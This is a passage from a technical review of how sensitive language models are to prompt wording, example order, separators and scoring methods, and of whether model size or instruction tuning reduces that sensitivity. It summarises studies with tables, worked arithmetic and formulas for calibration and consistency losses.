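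Recency bias, the tendency to favour answers near the end of the prompt, is the bias that most directly makes order matter. In one SST-2 prompt, most of the examples were positive but the last was negative, and the model labelled nearly 90% of the test sentences negative. On LAMA, the model gave the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth example's 16.1 points too often.

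Common token bias is a model's tendency to predict words that were frequent in its training text. On DBPedia, which has equal numbers of texts in 14 categories, GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". This bias doesn't depend on the examples, but it can add to the other two biases.

Zhao and colleagues found that the combined effect is often a simple shift in the label probabilities, which can be measured and removed. Their method, contextual calibration, has three steps:

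1. Keep the instruction and examples, but replace the test input with something that has no content, such as "N/A". Record the probability *c* that the model gives each label.
2. Run the real test input and divide each label's probability *p* by its *c*.
3. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and choose the label with the highest value.

Suppose the model gives "N/A" a 0.7 probability of being positive and 0.3 of being negative, and gives a real review 0.6 and 0.4. The review's probabilities divided by those for "N/A" are 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.857 and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.333, which rescale to about 0.39 and 0.61. The prediction changes from positive to negative because the model gave "positive" a lower probability for the review than for "N/A". With two labels, this is equivalent to raising the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 70%. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three empty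 inputs because the choice of input affects the result.

Calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 points, and GPT-3 2.7B with calibration sometimes beat GPT-3 175B without it, by as much as 19.3 points. The two models' accuracy varied about equally before calibration, but the larger model's varied much less afterwards. On the six classification datasets with four examples, the average deviation fell from 9.8 points to 3.8 for the 175B model and from 9.4 to 7.7 for the 2.7B. Much of the large model's instability was therefore a bias that calibration could remove by simple division, while most of the small model's instability remained. Lu and colleagues likewise found that calibrating GPT-2 1.5B made it more accurate but left its scores highly variable.

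These deviations come from five random sets of examples per dataset, so they reflect the choice of examples as well as their order. Zhao and colleagues also didn't balance the labels within each set. This left more room for majority label bias, which may explain why they found the uncalibrated 175B model so much less steady than Lu and colleagues did.

### Order effects in newer families

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the best recent comparison within model families in *Order Matters*. For each dataset, they drew ten sets of examples and tried ten random orders of each set on 500 test questions. Prompts had two examples per label for most classification tasks and eight examples for mathematics. The table gives the standard deviation across orders, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest model in each family. AG News, which involves sorting news stories into four topics,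 has its own column because it accounts for so much of the result.

| Family | Sizes | All seven datasets | AG News | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B → 7B | 2.2 → 1.2 | 4.6 → 1.2 | 1.8 → 1.2 |
| Gemma | 2B → 7B | 2.2 → 1.6 | 5.3 → 1.0 | 1.6 → 1.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B → 9B | 2.0 → 1.1 | 4.7 → 0.9 | 1.6 → 1.2 |
| Llama 3 | 1B → 8B | 1.8 → 2.8 | 3.8 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 1.5B → 7B | 3.6 → 2.9 | 5.9 → 4.6 | 3.2 → 2.6 |

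Li and colleagues conclude that smaller models are slightly more variable. Their results support this in four of the five model families, but without AG News the difference disappears in Gemma and shrinks in the other three. On GSM8K, the larger model varied more in three of the five families. Most of these differences are also tiny, since one percentage point is five questions out of 500.

In the Llama 3 family, the larger model was more sensitive to order because of DBPedia, where the 8B model's deviation was 8.8 points. In a further test with 128 orders, the 8B model averaged only 33% on DBPedia, against 78% for the 3B, and its best order reached 64%. So a larger model can still have an isolated weakness that a smaller model in the same family lacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, whose size is undisclosed, also had a high deviation on DBPedia, at 6.1 points compared with 2.3 overall.

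Reordering a set of examples changed scores almost as much as replacing the set, with average deviations of 1.97 and 2.25 points respectively. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders on a few hundred extra labeled questions was enough to find one with over 98% of the best order's accuracy. But the search has to be repeated for each task, because the best order for GSM8K did no better than an average one on MATH, another mathematics test, and vice versa.

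### A single character between examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the examples in a few-shot prompt, whereas FormatSpread changes many parts of a layout together. They tried 30 characters, including a line break, a comma and a hash sign, on four open instruction-tuned models. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, with the spread in brackets.

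| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7–52.0 (18.3) | 41.9–47.7 (5.8) | 22.3–51.4 (29.1) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2–80.2 (16.1) | 67.2–69.8 (2.6) | 35.0–74.9 (40.0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1–65.0 (25.0) | 47.0–48.8 (1.8) | 77.6–82.6 (5.1) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8–60.2 (29.4) | 59.2–69.7 (10.5) | 65.0–81.4 (16.4) |

The 70B Llama model had a slightly narrower spread than the 8B on MMLU and ARC-Challenge but a much wider one on CommonsenseQA, so the larger model was not consistently less sensitive. GPT-4o had the widest spread on MMLU, at 45.6 points, but this depends heavily on a few characters. It scored between 65% and 79% with 27 of the 30 characters and only 33% with a question mark. The researchers also scored GPT-4o differently, using a custom filter to extract an answer from its written response, so some of the gap could come from answers that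 were extracted incorrectly.

In Su and colleagues' MMLU results, the 70B model always wins when every model gets the same character. Among the three smaller models, Qwen leads for 25 characters and Gemma for five. Llama-3.1-8B comes first only if its rivals are given a worse character than it is. The paper's claim that the choice of character can put any model in the lead is therefore stronger than these scores support.

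The simplest remedy was to add a line to the prompt naming the separator. This raised average accuracy for all three models that the researchers tried it on. On CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B went from 29.9% to 57.8% and the 70B model from 52.2% to 77.8%. But it did not reliably make the models less sensitive to the choice of separator. The 70B model's spread on that test fell from 40 points to 18, but the 8B model's grew from 29 to 46, because accuracy rose far more with some characters than with others. A line break or an exclamation mark was usually a safe choice.

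Su and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on data with randomly varied separators, which brought no consistent improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. But after ordinary fine-tuning, the 3B model's MMLU scores varied by only 1.2 points across separators, compared with 16 points for the 70B model. A small model can therefore be less sensitive to separators than a much larger one, though fine-tuning may be the reason, since the study didn't compare the tuned models with the untuned one.

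### Hundreds of examples

Recent models can take far longer prompts than GPT-3 could, so a prompt can hold hundreds or thousands of examples. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, 2024) shuffled the examples in classification prompts and counted how many predictions changed, mostly using models of about 7B parameters. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling ten.

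That holds for random orders. When the researchers grouped the examples by label, a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long prompts lost 25.7 points on a dataset with 151 labels, at 1,169 examples. With few examples, grouping made little difference because most labels had only one or two examples. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit advertising, reports a similar pattern in a two-label task. Sensitivity to order fell quickly as examples were added, but grouping them by label produced a strong recency bias.

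*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), whose experiments include the newer small models Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3, found that attention still favours examples near the end of the prompt. With twelve examples, other components offset this bias, so reordering makes no difference on average, though it may still help on some prompts and hurt on others.

When a task needs reasoning, adding examples may make a model more sensitive to their order. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 examples with worked solutions and compared five random orders. Scores varied little on classification, but on mathematics and detective stories they varied more as the number of examples grew, both in Qwen2.5-14B and in Qwen3-14B with thinking mode on. Chung and colleagues suggest that models learn a procedure from worked solutions, so the sequence matters as it would in a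 course. Arranging the examples so that each topic led gradually into the next raised the score by up to 5.42 points on one mathematics task with 64 examples. Both models are 14B, so the results don't show whether a larger model would be less sensitive to order.

### When prompts have no examples

Most people who use an instruction-tuned model ask for what they want without giving examples, so example order doesn't affect them. Examples may also no longer help much on reasoning tasks. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that traditional worked examples are largely ineffective for current open models.

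Leaving out the examples avoids the ordering problem, but it may make the model more sensitive to changes in wording and layout. Qin and colleagues found that few-shot examples reduced internal sensitivity, and that even one example reduced it substantially.

Models can also be sensitive to the order of other parts of a prompt. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) covers models that choose from a list of options, such as the links on a web page. Reordering the options lowered the score of a 27B model by only about three points less than that of a 2.2B model. The effect also builds up over multi-step tasks. By the tenth step of a web task, nine of the ten models had a more than 50% chance of taking a different path when the options were reordered, and the other had a 46.6% chance.

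The order of examples still matters when testing base models, which generally need examples to show them the task, and when sorting text into custom categories. It also matters for benchmark results, because tests such as MMLU often put examples in the prompt. One small model's lead of one or two points over another could depend on which example came last.

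## How much of the measured sensitivity is real, and where does it come from?

A benchmark score can change with the prompt even when the model makes the same choices, because the prompt can change the format of an answer and the scoring program may then fail to recognise it. Scores can also vary more at middling accuracy than near 100%. Either effect can make a small model look more sensitive than a large one even when both respond to wording in much the same way.

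### Right answers marked wrong

Changing the prompt template can change a model's score even when the model chooses the same answer. For example, exact prefix matching checks whether the response begins with the expected answer, ignoring capitals and spacing. If the correct option is B and the model replies "The answer is B.", this method marks the response wrong. With a template that ends in "Answer:", the model might reply "B", which the method marks correct.

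Probability ranking avoids this problem because it counts the valid option to which the model gives the highest probability as the answer, without reading a response. Sclar and colleagues used it for most of their FormatSpread results, but they also compared the two methods by making thirty single changes to the layout of each of their 53 tasks. Accuracy moved by at least five points for 24% of these changes under prefix matching and 11% under probability ranking. The median spread over ten templates was also higher with prefix matching, at 12 to 28 points depending on the model.

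Part of the difference came from responses that matched none of the valid options. In Falcon-7B, the share of responses that matched any option, right or wrong, had a correlation with accuracy of at least 0.93. Low scores therefore occurred mostly when many responses matched no option. Some of those responses may have been right answers in an unexpected form, and others may have been real failures to attempt the task.

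Probability ranking can mislead too. Under ranking, LLaMA-2-7B scored 4.3% on the stereotype task with colons and 82.6% without. Under prefix matching, the order reversed, with 61.2% with colons and 33.2% without. The model can evidently do the task with colons if it writes the right answer 61% of the time, so the 4.3% reflects the scoring method more than the model's ability.

### Replacing the scorer with a judge

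*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring methods cause much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies. The researchers tested four open instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three closed ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. They scored the responses with each benchmark's conventional method, where one existed, and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the two answers matched.

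The conventional way to score multiple-choice tests was a form of probability ranking. One of the templates asks the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that obeys will start with "I", so the probability of each option at that point is weak evidence of which one it would choose.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range of the judged scores as 17 points, but twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can span at most about 2.5 points, so 1.7 is more likely.) Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and averaged the correlations between the rankings. An average of 1 would mean that every template ranks the models in the same order.

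| Test | Models ranked | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Four open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Four open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama and three closed | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge made no difference on MATH because the conventional scorer there is a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, so careful rules can work as well as a judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking of the four open models still changed considerably from one template to another.

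The improvement also appears in an older model, Llama-2-7B-chat, where scoring with the judge cut the deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%. Some of the instability that researchers reported in 2023 therefore probably came from the scoring rather than the models.

Hua and colleagues also had three people mark the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the model was right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve. This share ranged from 88% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, to 52% on GPQA Diamond. For the remaining 27% of questions overall, the model's success depended on the template, even though people did the marking and random sampling was turned off. The researchers take the results as further evidence that templates hardly matter, but the claim that prompt sensitivity is an artefact is much stronger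 for test scores, where such changes can cancel out, than for individual answers, which are what most users see.

### Checks with other scoring methods

A judge is also a language model, so its verdicts may depend on wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items under two wordings of the same instruction. It ran each wording twice and subtracted the judge's disagreement with itself on identical prompts. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Within one family, parameter count did not predict a judge's stability.

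Comparing a response with a known answer is easier than rating coherence, and Hua and colleagues got similar results on ARC-Challenge when they replaced the judge with GPT-4o-mini. The one exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose apparent sensitivity was four times as high when it judged its own responses. Its scores had a deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

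In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had models write the letter of their answer, then altered the prompts in several ways. For each type of change, the table gives the largest drop in accuracy from the original prompt, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Padding means extra characters, such as spaces or quotation marks, at the start and end of the prompt.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
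|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

Paraphrasing lowered the open models' scores by about a point at most, which fits what Hua and colleagues found for rewording. Typing and spacing errors lowered every model's score by at least six points, and the scorer is unlikely to explain that drop because the models only had to write a letter. Larger models lost about two points less than smaller ones in the same family. The effect of padding showed no steady trend with model size in Qwen3, where the 8B model did worst.

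Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variation in a model's correctness to changes in the prompt. They ran each prompt only once, so their estimate includes random variation between runs and is an upper limit.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) shows how misleading random variation can be. Ku gave eight reasoning models questions from the American law school admission test with three prompts: a bare question, a detailed method with an expert persona, and an instruction to reply with the letter alone. On 77 questions, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1%, a statistically significant difference. On 1,037 other questions, it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%, so the spread shrank from 17 points to 1.5. From chance alone, a score near 60% has a standard error of up to 5.6 points on 77 questions, compared with 1.5 on 1,037.

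### The ceiling on spread

A model that averages 96% can gain at most four points from a better template. If its scores vary by equal amounts above and below the average, its spread can't exceed eight points. For a model that averages 55%, the same limit is 90 points.

The difference matters even when no score is close to its limit. Suppose all questions are equally hard, and a clumsy template halves both models' odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The stronger model's odds fall from 24 to 1 to 12 to 1, so its accuracy drops from 96% to 92.3%. The weaker model's accuracy drops from 55% to 37.9%. The same proportional change in odds lowers accuracy by 3.7 points for the stronger model and 17.1 points for the weaker one.

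Larger models usually score higher, so a table that shows them with higher accuracy and smaller spread may be measuring accuracy twice.

The ARC-Challenge results from Hua and colleagues, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, show how much the choice of scale matters. The last two columns use calculations based on the means and deviations in those results. One divides each deviation by the largest deviation possible for that mean, and the other converts the deviation into an approximate change in the odds of a right answer.

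| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Share of maximum possible deviation | Typical change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 0.94 | 2.5% | 7% |
| Ministral-8B | 83.5 | 1.05 | 2.8% | 8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 85.9 | 0.63 | 1.8% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.3 | 0.48 | 1.6% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.7 | 0.50 | 2.1% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.9 | 0.50 | 2.5% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.2 | 0.37 | 1.9% | 10% |

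The most accurate models are the least sensitive when deviations are measured in raw points. Sensitivity shows no trend with accuracy when deviations are measured as a share of the maximum deviation, and the closed models are slightly more sensitive than the open ones when deviations are measured in odds. All the deviations are small, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The ceiling does not always explain why larger models are less sensitive. In the 2021 tests of example order on SST-2, GPT-3 2.7B was about ten times as sensitive as GPT-3 175B, even when sensitivity was measured as a share of the maximum deviation.

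The ceiling also affects tests meant to show that a model is stable. Ku tested whether scores with different prompts were equivalent to within two points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine comparisons. The 7B and 8B models passed none, although their overall scores on the 1,037 questions moved by only 1.3 and 1.5 points. Ku attributes this to higher variability at lower accuracy. Establishing the same degree of stability takes many more questions when a score is near 60% than when it is near 98%.

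### Are better answers more stable?

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, found a strong negative correlation between accuracy and sensitivity across six models and several kinds of prompt. They measured sensitivity as the share of predictions that differed from the most common one when they altered the input text. The correlation was −0.88 when the models sampled at random from the most likely tokens, but only −0.55 when they always chose the most likely token. Random sampling seems to strengthen the link, probably because uncertain models have several answers with similar probabilities.

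A much larger analysis followed in August 2026. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, for 132,000 prompts in all. Some variants were paraphrases, while others added irrelevant background, vague wording or typing errors. Alibaba's Qwen-plus responded to every prompt, and Grok-4-fast scored the responses from 1 to 100. For each instruction, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of the eleven scores and fitted a line:

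mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The fitted line predicts a mean score of 88.2 for an instruction with a deviation of 5 points and 77.4 for one with a deviation of 15. It accounts for 70% of the variation in mean scores.

Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but it compares instructions given to a single model. It doesn't establish that more accurate models are more stable, let alone that larger ones are. Xie and colleagues also caution that smaller models may behave differently.

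Some of the relationship follows from the arithmetic. If all eleven responses score 94, the mean is 94 and the deviation is zero. If vague wording and typing errors lower five of the scores to 64, the mean falls to 80.4 and the deviation rises to 14.9, which is close to the fitted line. The judge also saw all eleven responses together and was told to give different scores even for subtle differences, so it may have exaggerated the variation.

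The same paper has evidence that scores can become more stable even as quality falls. Xie and colleagues rewrote prompts to add technical terms and explicit directions. For code, the mean score rose from 77.2 to 83.2 and the deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7. For creative writing, the deviation fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but the mean also fell, from 78.9 to 72.6. The ceiling can't have caused the lower deviation in creative writing, because the scores moved away from it.

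### The Taylor-expansion account

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* offers a mathematical account of why prompts with the same meaning produce different outputs. Each layer of a language model represents the prompt as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The account uses these symbols:

- **h**₀ and **h**₁ are the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, at the same layer.
- Δ**h** is the difference between them, **h**₁ − **h**₀.
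- *y* is a possible next token, usually the letter of the correct option.
- π(*y* | **h**) is the probability that the model gives to *y* when the hidden state is **h**.
- **g** is the gradient of log π(*y* | **h**) at **h**₀. It lists how fast the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a curved function by a straight line near one point. Here it gives:

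log π(*y* | **h**₁) − log π(*y* | **h**₀) ≈ **g** · Δ**h**

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. The approximation leaves out terms that depend on the square of the distance between the hidden states, so it is reliable only when the states are close together.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the dot product of two vectors can't be larger in size than the product of their lengths. A vector's length, written ‖**g**‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To the same approximation, then:

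|log π(*y* | **h**₁) − log π(*y* | **h**₀)| ≤ ‖**g**‖ × ‖Δ**h**‖

If ‖**g**‖ is 0.05 and ‖Δ**h**‖ is 20, the log probability can change by at most 1, so the probability can rise or fall by a factor of up to about 2.7. The actual change also depends on the angle between Δ**h** and **g**. If they are perpendicular, the first-order change is zero, however far apart the hidden states are.

The paper tested eleven models from four families, none larger than 4B. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. The language models moved equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier in the same paper moved images of the same class closer together over most of its layers. Within each family, models with a higher average bound tended to disagree more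 between pairs of prompts, by the measure Zhuo and colleagues introduced.

To test whether this distance causes sensitivity, the researchers replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through the model. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they replaced it a quarter of the way through, and to 0.73 at three quarters. This supports their explanation, but the method itself produces some of the pattern, because a later replacement leaves fewer layers in which the two prompts could diverge again.

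The researchers also measured how much of the variation in logits came from the template and how much from the question. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The template accounted for more than the question in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

This doesn't mean that templates affect accuracy more than questions do. A template that ends in "Answer:" makes an option letter a likely next token, and some of the twelve templates don't end with a cue like this. The cue can raise the logits of A, B, C and D together without changing which is highest. The study therefore has the same weakness as probability ranking, because its measure depends on both how likely the model is to output a letter next and which letter it ranks highest.

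The bound has no term for parameter count, so model size could affect it only through the gradient or the distance. The tests cover models only up to 4B parameters. A higher bound allows a larger change but doesn't guarantee one. The bound may also be looser in larger models, because their hidden states usually have more dimensions, and random directions in higher-dimensional spaces tend to be closer to perpendicular.

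A change in log probability also doesn't necessarily change the answer. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.90 and its nearest rival 0.05, the rival's probability relative to the right option's has to grow by a factor of more than 18 to overtake it. At 0.45 and 0.40, a factor of just over 1.125 is enough. Two models with equally unstable hidden states could therefore change their answers at different rates because one is more confident. The account explains why wording can matter, but not whether adding parameters makes wording matter less.

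### Comparing sizes at equal accuracy

To isolate the effect of model size, a study would need to use models trained with the same recipe, test them on many of the same prompts, score them the same way, and compare them at equal accuracy. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each prompt twice, and running each one several times would separate the effect of wording from chance.

Equal accuracy is the hardest condition to meet. Giving the larger model harder questions would lower its score, but its answers to those questions might also depend more on wording. Researchers could instead choose questions on which both models scored 70%, but those scores would partly reflect luck, so they would have to choose the questions with one set of prompts and measure sensitivity with another. A better design would test each model on many tasks, plot its sensitivity against its accuracy, and compare the two curves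 over the range of accuracy they share.

One pair of results from Lu, Schuff and Gurevych comes close to such a comparison by accident. On CommonsenseQA, with background knowledge added to the prompt, Flan-T5 scored 76.0% at 770M parameters and 77.0% at 11B. The larger model was slightly less sensitive to altered inputs, at 0.25 against 0.31. With a plain instruction instead, the smaller model was less sensitive, at 0.23 against 0.34, but it answered only 26% of the questions correctly.

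## Does instruction tuning make models robust to rewording?

Instruction tuning raises a model's average score across prompts, but the evidence is mixed on whether it also narrows the spread of scores. Qin and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were less sensitive internally, yet Sclar and colleagues measured a substantial spread in Falcon-7B-Instruct. Most of the experiments below suggest that tuning makes a model more consistent mainly on wordings and tasks that resemble its training data.

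### Familiar and unfamiliar instructions

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had 36 graduate students write 319 new instructions for tasks from the MMLU and BIG-bench benchmarks. They compared these with instructions from each model's tuning data. The table gives mean accuracy and the standard deviation across instructions.

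| Model | Familiar instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3 ± 1.7 | 54.2 ± 5.1 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4 ± 2.1 | 59.2 ± 5.2 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 ± 2.3 | 49.8 ± 2.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1 ± 2.3 | 38.5 ± 4.7 |
| Alpaca-13B | 49.1 ± 2.3 | 43.9 ± 4.9 |

(The paper prints 14.0 for the last deviation, but the deviations for its four groups of tasks average 4.9.)

New instructions lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average in these results, although the loss given in the paper's text is over five points. The deviation at least doubled in four of the five models. Tuning made the models fairly steady across the instructions they were trained on, but not across equally valid new ones.

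Flan-T5-11B did better, on average, with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one. On MMLU, most of the models lost less than a point, probably because the students' instructions for it were close to familiar ones in the model's internal representations. Sun and colleagues also tested Flan-T5 at sizes from 80M to 11B, and the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar instructions did not shrink as the models grew.

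### Base models and their tuned versions

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, compared base models directly with the tuned versions that their developers released. Their index needs no correct answers. Take *N* prompts with the same meaning, and let *y*ⱼ be the model's response to prompt *x*ⱼ and *L*ⱼ the length of that response in tokens. The sensitivity is:

1/(*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*L*ⱼ) × |log P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) − log P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)|

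Each term compares a response's probability under the prompt that produced it with its probability under another prompt. Dividing by length puts long and short responses on the same scale. The index is 0 if the wording doesn't affect these probabilities. A value of 1.1 means changing the prompt typically changes the probability per token by a factor of about three.

| Model | New templates, multiple-choice questions (base → tuned) | Paraphrases, open-ended requests (base → tuned) |
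|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.25 → 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.28 → 0.63 |

Instruction tuning made three of the four models less sensitive to the template of a multiple-choice question, but made all four more sensitive to paraphrases of open-ended requests. The second result isn't necessarily a fault, because two paraphrases of a request for a poem can lead to two good poems, and a confident model will give each poem a low probability under the prompt that led to the other.

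Developers' tuning usually includes training on human preferences, so Chatterjee and colleagues also tuned two base models on instructions alone. They used FLAN, a collection of tasks that includes many multiple-choice questions in many templates. Llama-2-7B's sensitivity to multiple-choice templates fell from 1.12 to 0.23, but its sensitivity to paraphrases stayed at 0.16. The model became less sensitive only to template changes, the kind of variation in its training data.

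Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to rewording. OLMo-7B was more sensitive than OLMo-1B on multiple-choice questions and about equally sensitive on open-ended requests. Adding a single solved example to the prompt often helped more than tuning did. It cut the Mistral-7B base model's sensitivity to templates from 1.22 to 0.20, but reduced the tuned version's sensitivity only from 1.46 to 1.39.

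### A controlled comparison

Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the models themselves so they could change one part of the training at a time. They trained each of four base models on 48 datasets covering tasks such as question answering, summarisation and sentiment classification. They then tested the models on 11 datasets with tasks that did not appear in training, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each test dataset had 5 to 15 human-written templates. For a question about causes, one template is "Select the most plausible cause" and another is "Help me choose the more likely cause".

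The main measure, Rouge-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the response and the reference answer share in the same order, then compares its length with the length of each text. If the reference is "A tall person was sitting in front of me" and the model writes "A tall person", the shared sequence covers all three words of the response and three of the nine in the reference. The score is the harmonic mean of 3/3 and 3/9, which is 0.5. If the reference is "yes" and the model writes "The answer is yes", the score is only 0.4. Rouge-L therefore depends on an answer's form as well as its correctness.

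Ordinary tuning used one template per training dataset. The last two columns show the effect of training on all the templates, with each batch (the examples the model processes together) using a single template.

| Model | Base: average | Base: spread | Ordinary tuning: average | Ordinary tuning: spread | All templates, one per batch: average | All templates, one per batch: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
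| Llama3.2-1B | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.479 | 0.419 | 0.534 | 0.271 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.060 | 0.114 | 0.639 | 0.211 | 0.645 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.093 | 0.193 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 0.563 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.634 | 0.337 | 0.653 | 0.298 |

Ordinary instruction tuning raised the average score in all four models but widened the spread across prompt templates in three of them. Before tuning, those three scored close to zero with nearly every template, so their scores had little room to vary. Qwen3-8B could already do many of the tasks, and its spread narrowed. As a share of the average score, the spread fell in all four models. In Llama3.2-1B, for example, it fell from 116% to 87%.

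Training on more templates helped the small models most. The worst-template score rose from 0.210 to 0.363 in Llama3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 in Qwen3-0.6B. Training on all the templates also takes more steps, so Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the single-template versions of these two models for five passes through the data instead of one. The worst-template scores of those versions reached only 0.242 and 0.354, so longer training doesn't explain most of the gain. In Llama3.1-8B, the worst-template score fell from 0.519 to 0.493 with varied templates.

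The paper reports that a gap between the best and worst templates remained with every method. Averaged over the four models, the gap was 57% of performance with ordinary tuning and about 40% to 47% with the methods designed for robustness. On individual models, it ranged from 30% for one method on Llama3.1-8B to 87% for ordinary tuning on Llama3.2-1B.

The improvement from varied templates also depends on the scoring method. With probability ranking, training with one template per batch changed the spread by less than 1.5 points in every model, widening it slightly in both Llama models and narrowing it slightly in both Qwen models. Varied templates may therefore have taught the models to write answers in the expected form under more wordings, without making their choice of answer more consistent.

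### Penalties for inconsistency

Ordinary tuning minimises cross-entropy (CE), which is low when the model gives the correct response a high probability. Two methods add a term that penalises the model for treating equivalent prompts differently.

The first, prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL), is a form of consistency regularisation. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to possible output tokens under two wordings:

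loss = λ₁ × CE(first wording) + λ₂ × CE(second wording) + λ₃ × JS(*p*, *q*)

Here *p* and *q* are the two sets of probabilities, averaged over the tokens of the response, and the λs are weights, which the study set to 1. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of two sums over the possible tokens, one of *p* log(*p*/*m*) and one of *q* log(*q*/*m*), where *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2. If one wording gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.10. It is zero when the two wordings give identical probabilities, and it can't exceed 0.69.

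The second method, contrastive instruction tuning (CoIN), works on hidden states instead of output probabilities. It takes the hidden state *h* for one question, the state *h*⁺ for the same question in another template, and two states *h*⁻ for a different question, one of them in the same template as *h*. It adds this term to the cross-entropy:

−log [ exp(sim(*h*, *h*⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(*h*, *h*⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(*h*, *h*⁻)/τ) ) ]

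Here, sim is the cosine of the angle between two states, and the study set the constant τ to 0.05. Suppose the same question in another template has a similarity of 0.8, and the different question has similarities of 0.7 in the same template and 0.5 in another. The term is then about 0.13. If the different question's similarity in the same template rose to 0.9, the term would rise to about 2.13. The training therefore pushes the model to group prompts by what they ask rather than by their template.

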